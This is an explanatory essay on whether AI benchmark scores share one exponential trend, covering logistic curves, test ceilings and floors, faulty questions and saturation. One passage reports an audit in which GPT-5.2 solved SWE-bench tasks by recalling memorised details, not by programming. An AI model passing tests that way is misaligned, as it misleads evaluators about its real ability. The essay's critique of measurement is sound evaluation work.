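# Do AI benchmarks of different kinds share one exponential trend?

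## What does it mean to say that AI benchmarks share one exponential trend?

AI developers and outside researchers measure progress by comparing models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A typical chart plots scores against release dates, usually for frontier models, meaning those among the most capable when they were released. Benchmarks test very different skills, from graduate-level science to office work to logic puzzles, yet scores on many of them rise in a similar way. Some commentators take this similarity as a sign that all benchmarks follow one exponential trend.

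The best-known version of the claim comes from Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, in *The Shape of the Thing* (12 March 2026). He began with a graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own, produced by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He acknowledged that the graph has critics, but wrote that "most graphs of AI ability have that same curve". He then charted four tests that he called hard and diverse: GPQA Diamond, GDPval, Humanity's Last Exam and Pencil Puzzle Bench. He wrote that each showed rapid gains, with few signs of a slowdown until models neared the maximum score.

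Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had already combined METR's graph with GDPval in a blog post of 27 September 2025, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* sets out his reasoning. METR's graph then showed the length of tasks models could complete doubling about every seven months, with the newest models past two hours. Those tasks come from software engineering, so Schrittwieser added GDPval, which covers many occupations, and found the best models close to human experts there too. He projected that models would work through a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match experts in many industries before the end of that year. He compared people who spoke of stagnation in AI to the politicians and journalists who treated Covid-19 as a remote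 possibility while case numbers were doubling.

### What the tests ask

GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer with a search engine. The score is the percentage of correct answers. For comparison, Mollick gives 34% for graduate students who use Google outside their own field and about 70% for those inside it. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that academics wrote across many subjects, is scored the same way.

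OpenAI's GDPval test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, according to PPC Land. Professionals compare a model's finished work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The usual headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so it depends on the quality of the human's work as well as the model's.

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tests models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 varieties, drawn from a database of 62,231. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and a program can check every move against the rules. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved, either in a single attempt or over many turns in which the model may check its work.

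ARC-AGI also comes up constantly in this debate. Case and Danger call it "a test of fluid reasoning" in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Fluid reasoning means solving unfamiliar problems rather than recalling facts. The first two versions show a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden transformation. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the score is again the percentage solved. The third version puts the test-taker in an interactive environment.

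METR's task suite consists mainly of software tasks that a model either completes or fails. METR records how long skilled people need for each task, then uses these results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. A time horizon is measured in minutes or hours, so it has no built-in maximum, while scores on the other five tests cannot exceed 100%.

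### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period. It grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period, without an upper limit. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. It starts almost exponentially, is steepest at its midpoint and levels off at a maximum. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (on the blog Astral Codex Ten) gives the example of an epidemic, in which each patient infects others and cases multiply until most people have caught the disease and only a few remain to infect.

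The three series below all start at 3. The linear one adds 10 each time, the exponential one doubles, and the logistic one has a maximum of 100.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 | 13 | 23 | 33 | 43 | 53 | 63 | 73 | 83 |
| Exponential | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 | 768 |
| Logistic | 3 | 6 | 11 | 20 | 33 | 50 | 67 | 80 | 89 |

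The exponential and logistic series are hard to tell apart for the first three periods, and a little measurement noise would hide the difference. By the sixth period, the exponential series has reached 192 and the logistic series 67.

The doubling time of an exponential is the time the quantity takes to double. The essay *Exponentially counterintuitive* gives a rule of thumb that something growing by x% a week doubles in about 72/x weeks. The rule works for months too, so METR's seven-month doubling time corresponds to growth of roughly 10% a month. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, which Mollick published on 20 October 2026, counts eight doublings on METR's measure, from a four-minute task for GPT-4 to 17 hours of work in April 2026. Four minutes doubled eight times is 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. After that, Mollick writes, METR could no longer measure the strongest models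 accurately with its existing methods.

Mollick has not always meant the same curve by "exponential", so agreeing that the graphs look alike leaves open what they have in common. In *The Twilight of the Chatbots* (30 June 2026) he wrote that METR's measure, a similar one from the UK's AI Security Institute, and GDPval were all rising "at a better than exponential rate", which would mean that doubling times keep getting shorter. But *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply to his March post, reports that he had once added an asterisk to the claim on X, saying that he "technically" meant logistic improvement. Under logistic growth the doubling time lengthens, and eventually there are no more doublings.

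### Do the curves have the same form?

The weakest version of the claim is that progress on each benchmark is exponential, though doubling times may differ. An analyst can test this by fitting an exponential, a straight line and a logistic curve to the same scores and comparing their errors. If a curve fits well, the points scatter on both sides of it. A long run of points on one side suggests a poor fit, and repeated errors in predicting results published after the fit are stronger evidence of one. The claim gains support if the exponential fits best on most benchmarks over a period long enough to distinguish the three curves. It fails if growth on most benchmarks has slowed as a logistic curve would predict.

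*Large language models are not improving exponentially* agrees that Mollick's four charts have the same basic curve, but argues that the curve is logistic. Its reason is that each test has a maximum score of 100%, and an exponential curve would rise past that limit.

METR's graph has no such maximum, and the dispute over its shape is harder to settle. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported "a fairly robust exponential trend" over several years. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the inflection point, where growth is steepest, had already passed. By their account, METR's own logistic fits had put it far in the future. Their analysis dates from February 2026, before the 17-hour reading that Mollick cites, so it needs checking against the newer data. Since both curves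 can reasonably be fitted to the same data, the data probably still cover only the stretch where the two look the same. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* concedes that it is "technically true" that all exponentials eventually flatten, but this is little help to a forecaster, who needs to know when the flattening starts.

The shape of a trend also depends on the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. Plotted over time, the best ECI scores form a nearly straight line, while time horizons curve upward over the same years. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the two graphs "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". If that is right, we can only say whether progress is exponential on a particular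 scale.

### Do they grow at the same rate?

The claim that AI benchmarks share one exponential trend can mean that progress on each is exponential or, more strongly, that their doubling times also agree within measurement error. Progress could be exponential on every benchmark but much faster on some than others, just as two savings accounts can both grow exponentially, one at 2% a year and the other at 10%.

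Mollick's own charts already make a single shared trend doubtful. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* reports a doubling time of 237 days from the legend on his GDPval chart, and estimates about eight months, by eye, for Humanity's Last Exam and roughly three months for Pencil Puzzle Bench. The first two are close to each other and to METR's seven months, but the third is much shorter. A score that doubles every 237 days almost triples in a year, whereas one that doubles every three months goes up sixteenfold. These are loose estimates, since the GDPval curve rests on five models and the puzzle chart shows only seven. More data could narrow the gap, but it would have to narrow a great deal for the trends to match.

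A fair comparison of growth rates also needs the same unit in every field. A rise from 20% to 40% of puzzles solved and a rise from one-hour to two-hour tasks are both doublings, but they are not necessarily equal amounts of progress. The obvious candidate for a common unit is the time a task takes a human. Similar doubling times in that unit for software, mathematics, science and clerical work would support the claim that these fields are improving at the same rate, while lasting differences would refute it.

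Benchmarks can share an exponential trend even if AI performs at different levels on them. Mollick writes in *The Twilight of the Chatbots* that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, trail the American frontier by six to twelve months on their own exponential curve. If that lag stayed constant, both groups would have the same doubling time. Similarly, models could be much better in one field of work than in another while improving equally fast in both. But Mollick's impressions also suggest that the rates differ. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* describes AI as going from terrible to superhuman at mathematics over the period, while remaining weak at long-form writing. It concludes that AI is improving "exponentially but unevenly", which is hard to reconcile with a single rate. This is a user's judgement, not a measurement, but Mollick is the best-known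 advocate of the claim that AI is improving exponentially.

### Do they have the same cause?

The strongest version of the claim is that scores rise together because they have one cause, such as a general ability that improves with each generation of models. Similar curves are weak evidence for this. *Exponentially counterintuitive* applies the same doubling rule to infections and investments, which grow for different reasons. Different curves don't rule out a common cause either, because a single ability could raise scores on an easy test to the maximum years before scores on a hard test began to rise.

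Almost any two things that rise over the same years will correlate. Comparing models released at about the same time would give better evidence of a common cause, by showing whether those that do unusually well on science questions also do unusually well on puzzles and office work. A common cause is also more plausible if a single change in how developers build or run a model raises every score. If developers can raise one score without changing the others, the scores may be rising together for separate reasons.

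One rival explanation is that developers now let models work longer on each problem. Waugh's results show that this can greatly improve scores without any change to the model. GPT-5.2 improved 81-fold on the puzzles between no reasoning and maximum effort, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.3% to 30.0% when it could check its work over many turns. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* suggests that the longer horizons on METR's graph might likewise mostly reflect longer runs. It also notes that GPT-5.4, the leader on the puzzle benchmark, cost $8.08 per attempt, compared with $0.40 for the older o3.

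Spending cannot be the whole explanation, though. Mollick reports in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* that a correct answer on GPQA used to cost 30 cents and now costs 0.04 cents, 750 times less. A model also has to be good enough to benefit from extra time, as the critical essay concedes, because a weaker one accumulates errors the longer it runs. Most published scores reflect both effort and ability, and a chart of scores against dates cannot separate the two.

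A rise on one benchmark is not enough to tell what produced it, because systems that work quite differently from language models can raise the same score. Case and Danger wrote a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2. They consider this comparable to the top three scores of 2025 on the private tasks, though the public and private tasks are not the same test.

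### Why forecasters care

The three versions of the claim lead to different predictions. Suppose that nobody has tracked AI on legal research over time, and that a first measurement finds today's models completing 15-minute tasks half the time. If benchmarks share only a form, the forecaster knows that this time horizon will grow exponentially but needs more measurements to know how fast. If they share a doubling time of seven months, one measurement is enough to predict that the horizon will reach eight hours in 35 months, after five doublings. With a doubling time of 14 months, it would take almost six years. If benchmarks share a cause, the forecaster has a reason to expect progress in legal research even before anyone measures it, and can watch for changes in that cause, which should change the trend.

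Large predictions already rely on this kind of reasoning. METR presented task length as a way to make benchmarks more useful for forecasting, and projected its trend as far as tasks that take a person a month. Fitting the trend to data from 2024 and 2025 alone made the projected date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's site, says that the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, uses the same concept and data. It argues that such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research work.

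Some readers have extended the trend well beyond software. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay in Gary Marcus's newsletter, quotes a post which predicted that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. The essay praises much of the work behind METR's graph and finds the technical report mostly careful about its scope, but it rejects generalizing from METR's tasks to all cognitive work. Only a trend that holds across fields would justify that generalization.

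## Can a score out of 100 grow exponentially?

A percentage score can double only a limited number of times. A score of 1.8% can double fewer than six times before reaching 100%, and a score above 50% can't double at all. Growth from a low score can still look exponential for a while, and the logistic curve shows how long.

### The logistic formula

The formula is easiest to understand through log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A model that gets half the questions right has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. At 90% the odds are 9 and the log-odds about 2.2, and at 10% the log-odds are about −2.2. Log-odds have no limit in either direction, so they can keep rising at a steady rate while the score stays below 100%. The logistic formula turns log-odds, written here as x, back into a score:

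score = 100% ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718

Suppose that the best models' log-odds on a test start at −4 and rise by 1 every six months.

| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score (%) | 1.8 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 26.9 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 95.3 |
| Growth factor | – | 2.64 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.86 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
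| Points gained | – | 2.9 | 7.2 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| Errors (%) | 98.2 | 95.3 | 88.1 | 73.1 | 50.0 | 26.9 | 11.9 | 4.7 |

The score multiplies by about 2.6 in the first six months and by only 1.08 in the last six. Its relative growth rate equals the rate at which the log-odds rise, times the share of questions the model gets wrong. At a score of 2%, the score grows at almost the same rate as the log-odds rise, so its growth looks exponential. At 50% it grows at half that rate, and at 95% at a twentieth.

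On a chart, this series would look exponential for the first year, then like a straight line from about 27% to 73%, and then like a plateau, even though the log-odds rise at the same rate throughout. The test sets the limit of 100%, so a score that levels off near it does not mean that the models have a limit too.

### Why early scores cannot show where the bend will come

The next table compares that series with two others that start at the same score. One is a true exponential that keeps the first growth factor of 2.64. The other is a logistic curve with the same rise of 1 every six months, but on a test where no model can score above 60%, perhaps because the answer key is wrong for the other 40% of questions.

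| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (%) | 1.8 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 33.0 | 87.0 | 229 |
| Logistic, maximum 100% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 26.9 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| Logistic, maximum 60% | 1.8 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 23.0 | 37.7 | 49.3 |

On a 200-question test, the scores after a year are about 25, 24 and 22 correct answers. Chance typically moves such a count by four or five, so an analyst with three results could not tell which curve the models were following. A year later the three curves reach 87%, 50% and 38%.

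More decimal places would not help much, because a low score depends on both the highest score a model could get on the test and how close models are to it. Models far from a high maximum can get the same score as models closer to a low one. The scores diverge only once the lower maximum begins to slow progress on its test. To estimate the maximum earlier, a forecaster has to check how many of the test's questions have a correct answer that a model could give.

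### One ability, two tests

So far the log-odds have simply risen by 1 every six months. How fast they rise on a real test depends on the test as well as on the models. A common formula, which belongs to a family of statistical models called item response theory, is:

log-odds = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this formula to put results from several mathematics tests on one scale. A test's difficulty is the ability at which a model gets half the questions right, and its discrimination is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Here ability rises by 1 every six months, from 0 to 7. The easy test has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 0.5, and the hard test has a difficulty of 5 and a discrimination of 2.

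| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test (%) | 26.9 | 37.8 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 73.1 | 81.8 | 88.1 | 92.4 |
| Hard test (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 50.0 | 88.1 | 98.2 |

Between months 24 and 30, ability rises by the same amount as in every other six-month period, but the easy test gains 9 points, its smallest gain so far, while the hard test gains 38. Someone who followed only the easy test could mistake this for a slowdown, and someone who followed only the hard test could mistake it for a breakthrough.

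Discrimination partly reflects which questions a test includes. If they are all about equally hard, models tend to go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them within a few releases. On a test that mixes easy and very hard questions, the same improvement takes years.

If a test has a maximum score and models improve at it steadily, its scores will follow an S-shaped curve. Tests with nothing else in common will therefore produce similar charts, so the resemblance between Mollick's charts is weak evidence that the scores share a rate of improvement.

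### Plotting errors or log-odds instead of scores

In the last six months of the first table, the score rises from 88.1% to 95.3%, an increase of only 8%, but errors fall from 11.9% to 4.7%, a drop of 60%. Errors hardly change in the first year, so a chart of errors on a logarithmic scale would seem to show progress speeding up just when the chart of scores seems to show it levelling off.

Both charts are correct, and the better choice depends on how it will be used. A company that pays someone to fix every mistake will care more about the 60%. A mathematician who needs only an occasional correct proof, and can check it easily, may care more about the early rise from 2% to 12%.

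A chart of log-odds treats successes and failures alike and turns this series into a straight line. It also magnifies small differences near the limits. A rise from 99% to 99.5% adds about as much to the log-odds as a rise from 50% to 67%, but on a 200-question test it is one more correct answer. If the answer key for that question is wrong, a clerical error will look like a large difference in ability. The conversion is reliable only when the analyst knows the highest and lowest scores the test really allows.

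### Real floors and ceilings

The lowest meaningful score, or floor, is often above 0%. Someone who guesses on every question of a four-option test will get about 25%. The highest score a test allows in practice, its ceiling, is often below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. A simple correction measures how far a model has come from floor to ceiling:

corrected score = (raw − guess) ÷ (maximum − guess)

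Epoch AI applies it to WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test where guessing earns a score above zero and some questions have a maximum score below 100%. Epoch sets any negative result to zero.

Suppose a model scores 94% on a four-option test. If every question is sound, the maximum is 100% and the corrected score is (94 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 92%. If faulty questions cap the test at 95%, the corrected score is (94 − 25) ÷ (95 − 25), or 98.6%. Lowering the assumed ceiling by five points cuts the model's corrected error rate from 8% to 1.4%. It also raises the log-odds by about 1.8, which is eleven months of progress at the pace in the first table.

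The real ceiling on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, is hard to determine. The website labindex cites an Epoch AI estimate that 5–10% of the questions are invalid, which would put the ceiling at about 95%. The best results are already slightly higher. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. The estimate, which is second-hand here, may overstate the number of faulty questions. But a model can also match a wrong answer key by luck, by having seen the key in training, or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the question, so a score above the ceiling may reflect errors in the key more than knowledge of science.

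Floors cause the same problem at the low end of the scale. Humanity's Last Exam started near zero because its organisers accepted questions only if the leading models of the time mostly failed them. Those models still got a few questions right afterwards, partly because the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, an apparent threefold rise. If luck accounted for 2 points of each score, the rise would be from 0.7% to 6%, more than eightfold. The true floor is unknown, so any doubling time based on the first few points of such a test is uncertain too. The article also warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

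### How many questions are faulty?

Test makers have sometimes badly underestimated how many of their problems contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In a later analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but cautiously assumed 10%. Then, in a notice dated 11 May 2026 on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these errors were real.

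The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed broadly the same.

A chart that joined old and new FrontierMath scores would therefore show a jump in June 2026 that didn't come from better models. The errors also undermine conclusions about what models could not do. According to the analysis that assumed 10% of the problems were faulty, less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, and a further 20%, not counting the faulty problems, was probably too hard for them. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors alone could account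 for all the problems that seemed out of reach.

Two audits by OpenAI show in more detail how a test can reject good work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem's description and changes the code, and it passes only if the changed code passes tests that the model cannot see. By early 2026 the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in about 82 of the problems (59.4%).

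The most common fault was a hidden test that required one particular way of solving the problem. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered the fixes for three.

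Faulty tests like these lower the ceiling on scores, but the audit also found a problem that raises them. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so each had been trained on at least some of the material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning used the software's release history to recall a parameter that the tests required but the description did not state. Solving a task this way raises the score without showing any improvement in programming.

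OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Later that year it audited SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 200 tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

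Models can pass some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If they failed all of them, no model could score much above 70%, but the best score was 80.3%. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The human reviewers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the pipeline's count. An analyst therefore cannot find a benchmark's highest possible score just by subtracting the share of faulty questions from 100%.

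The figures for Humanity's Last Exam measure disagreement among experts, so they need a different kind of caution. The final estimate is that experts dispute 15.4% of the public questions and about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The figure for that sample rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI argue that one reviewer is not enough, since an answer may depend on a decades-old paper that only another specialist knows. That is a fair defence of some questions, but the original reviewers were not expected to check every solution in full. The ceiling would be about 85% if all the disputed questions were unanswerable, and it is probably higher by an unknown amount.

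Even simple tests contain errors. Stanford AI Lab cites an error rate of up to 5% in GSM8K, a widely used set of primary-school mathematics problems. To find such errors without rereading the whole test, the lab flags questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers across models and sends them to experts. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it ranked as most suspicious were flawed.

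### How many benchmarks are saturated?

A benchmark becomes less useful once the best models score too close together to be told apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how many of 60 text benchmarks, taken mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers, had reached this point. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are close together but not near that level, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

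Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that chance could produce. For a test with n questions and scores s1 and s5, written as fractions, the calculation is:

chance gap = √[(s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) ÷ √n]

index = e^(−R²), where R = (s1 − s5) ÷ chance gap

The index is 1 if the scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. The study counts 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 with very high saturation.

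The finding that nearly half of the tests are saturated depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual estimate of chance variation divides by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of that number so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the results. Under their formula, a test with 400 questions counts as having only 20. If the best model scores 95% on that test and the fifth-best scores 92%, the gap expected from chance is 7.8 points and the index is 0.86, which is high. With all 400 questions counted, the gap expected from chance is 1.7 points and the index is 0.05, which is low.

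Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by using the full number of questions instead. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. Using the full number lowers the index for every benchmark, so it would almost certainly leave fewer than 29 in the saturated group. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

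The study also doesn't establish that half of all benchmarks are close to 100%. Since true ceilings are rarely known, it uses the best score so far as a stand-in, and the best models are always near that. If five models all scored about 20% on a very hard test, the index would be high. The study says that such a result should not count as solving the task, but its headline figure does not separate tests like this from solved ones.

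About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the upward trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference to saturation, but only four benchmarks kept them secret. Tests with more questions tended to be less saturated, partly because more questions shrink the chance gap in the formula. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has since applied the same index, with the same settings, to a collection that includes seven writing benchmarks.

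### What flat and steep stretches can show

The slow rise on SWE-bench Verified, which looked like a slowdown in programming ability, fits either slow or rapid improvement, depending on how many of the test's problems can be solved. In log-odds, going from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 in six months. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. As shares of that maximum, the two scores would be 89.6% and 96.8%, and the gain would be 1.25, more than three times as large. This probably overstates the gain, since GPT-5.2 solved some of the supposedly near-impossible tasks and may have remembered others.

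Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These two scores alone don't show that progress sped up, because they span the steep middle of the curve, where a steady rise in log-odds produces the largest gains in points. Evidence of acceleration would require several results in between, with log-odds rising faster in the later months than in the earlier ones. Some of the gain may also come from tests that accept incomplete fixes.

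A flat score doesn't prove that ability is still rising, either. If models had stopped improving at science, GPQA scores would look much as they do now. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists the best models at around 95% on 1 September 2026. Vals AI says it no longer runs the test on new releases because it is saturated, so any further progress has to be measured with other tests.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", along with many similar tests of science, mathematics and coding, but finds plenty of room for improvement on tasks that involve images, take longer or are harder to grade. When Epoch's staff photographed the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each one, the best models scored about 40%. On GraphWalks, a test of keeping track of large amounts of text,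 Claude Mythos reached 80%, when no earlier model had passed 40%. That jump shows that models were still improving at something while GPQA scores stayed flat. But it crosses the middle of the scale, where the same gain in ability raises the score most, so on its own it doesn't show that models were improving faster than before.

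## What shape do the knowledge, professional-task and puzzle curves have?

In *The Shape of the Thing*, Mollick drew an exponential curve through the scores on each of four tests. None of the four charts is good evidence of exponential growth. Scores on GPQA Diamond and GDPval no longer follow their curves, and a straight line fits the scores on Humanity's Last Exam about as well. Scores on Pencil Puzzle Bench stayed very low for years and then jumped, partly because of a change in how hard the models were set to think.

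*Large language models are not improving exponentially* reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, but its author judged most of the fits by eye. Most of those judgements hold when checked against the test makers' own papers and some later scores.

### GPQA Diamond

The scores on Mollick's chart of this science test run from about 12% to about 94%. His exponential reaches 100% at the end of 2025, and the chart draws it flat after that. All eight models released since the autumn of 2025 scored below the curve. If scores fell above or below a well-fitting curve at random, the chance of eight in a row falling below it would be 1 in 256. The real chance is higher, because models released within a few months of each other tend to get similar scores and because the critic picked out this run after seeing the chart. Still, a curve that ignores the 100% maximum should overshoot as it nears that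 maximum, which is where these eight models fall below it.

A rise from 12% to 25% counts as a full doubling on the chart, but a model could make that gain without learning any science, which the critic doesn't mention. Guessing would earn 25%, and a model that scores 12% does worse than that, probably because it often fails to give an answer in the required form.

The critic thinks a straight line from 30% to 93% would fit the models Mollick labels much better than the exponential, and an S-curve would fit better still. Later scores support the S-curve. Even if the line took four years to rise those 63 points, it would gain almost 8 points every six months and would have passed 100% by September 2026. The best score by then was GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, about two points above the best in March.

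### Humanity's Last Exam

Mollick's chart of this exam has nine models, starting in October 2024, and none reaches 40%. The critic estimates that the fitted exponential doubles about every eight months and would reach 100% in early 2027. The critic also sees a pattern in the errors, with the curve too high for the earliest and latest models and too low for those released between April and October 2025.

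An exponential that reaches 38% in March 2026 and doubles every eight months would have been at almost 9% in October 2024. Even o1 scored below that, at 8%, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 4.1% (University of Sydney, 2026). Scores this close to zero are unreliable, but these early ones differ from the exponential in the direction the critic describes.

The next table extends three curves from 38% in March 2026, roughly where the chart ends. The exponential doubles every eight months. The other two, a straight line and a logistic curve with a maximum of 100%, pass through both that point and 4% in October 2024.

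| | March 2026 | May 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 | March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (%) | 38 | 45 | 54 | 64 | 107 |
| Straight line (%) | 38 | 42 | 46 | 50 | 62 |
| Logistic (%) | 38 | 46 | 54 | 61 | 80 |

When comparing these forecasts with later results, we have to separate models that could use tools, such as web search, from those that relied on memory and reasoning alone. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that Scale AI's official leaderboard concentrates on models without tools. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists an official score of 46.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, submitted in May 2026. This score is closest to the logistic and exponential forecasts, but the straight-line forecast is only four points lower, and chance alone can move a score on 2,500 questions by about two points.

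The date of that score is also a problem. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a developer-reported score of 44.4% for the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, dated 19 February. The model would be well above all three curves if plotted in February. That result came out before Mollick published his chart, which has nothing above 40%, so his nine points did not include it. With so few points, adding one model would change the fit.

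Scores published without a clear statement about tools are higher. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* listed Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7%, a score the exponential would not reach until September. It also listed Meta's Muse Spark at 58.4%, while There's An AI For That gives 42.8%, 16 points lower, for a model of the same name. The exponential and the straight line are only 14 points apart in September, so someone could make either forecast look correct by choosing which kind of score to plot.

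Tools probably explain much of such gaps. Fortune (2025) reported in February that OpenAI's deep research, an agent that gathers information over 5 to 30 minutes, had scored 26.6%, compared with roughly 9% for the previous leaders, o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Deep research also ran on a newer model, o3, so the tripling overstates what tools alone contributed. Adding that score to a chart of models without tools would produce a huge leap in early 2025, followed by a year of slow progress.

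The questions also changed. Fortune described an exam of more than 3,000 questions. Scale AI says the finished version has 2,500, after the organisers acted on feedback and removed questions that could be answered by searching. Zoom points out that some leaderboards also mix scores on the full exam with scores on only the questions without images.

The critic's conclusion that a straight line fits about as well as the exponential is therefore fair. All the dated results above are from May 2026 or earlier, when the forecasts were still close together. A no-tools score from September would be a much better test of the straight line. Telling the exponential from the logistic curve would take longer, since their forecasts for September are only three points apart.

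### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) bases its headline scores on the 220 tasks released publicly. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, so each model's work was compared with a professional's nine times per task. The grading was meant to be blind, but the experts may sometimes have guessed who had done the work. For instance, OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

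When ties count toward the score, a model needs more than 50% to match human experts. Suppose two equally good accountants do the same tasks and graders call 10% of the comparisons a tie. Each accountant wins 45% of the time, so each has a win-or-tie score of 55%. A model that scores 50% with the same share of ties wins 40% of the comparisons and loses 50%, so it's slightly worse than the human.

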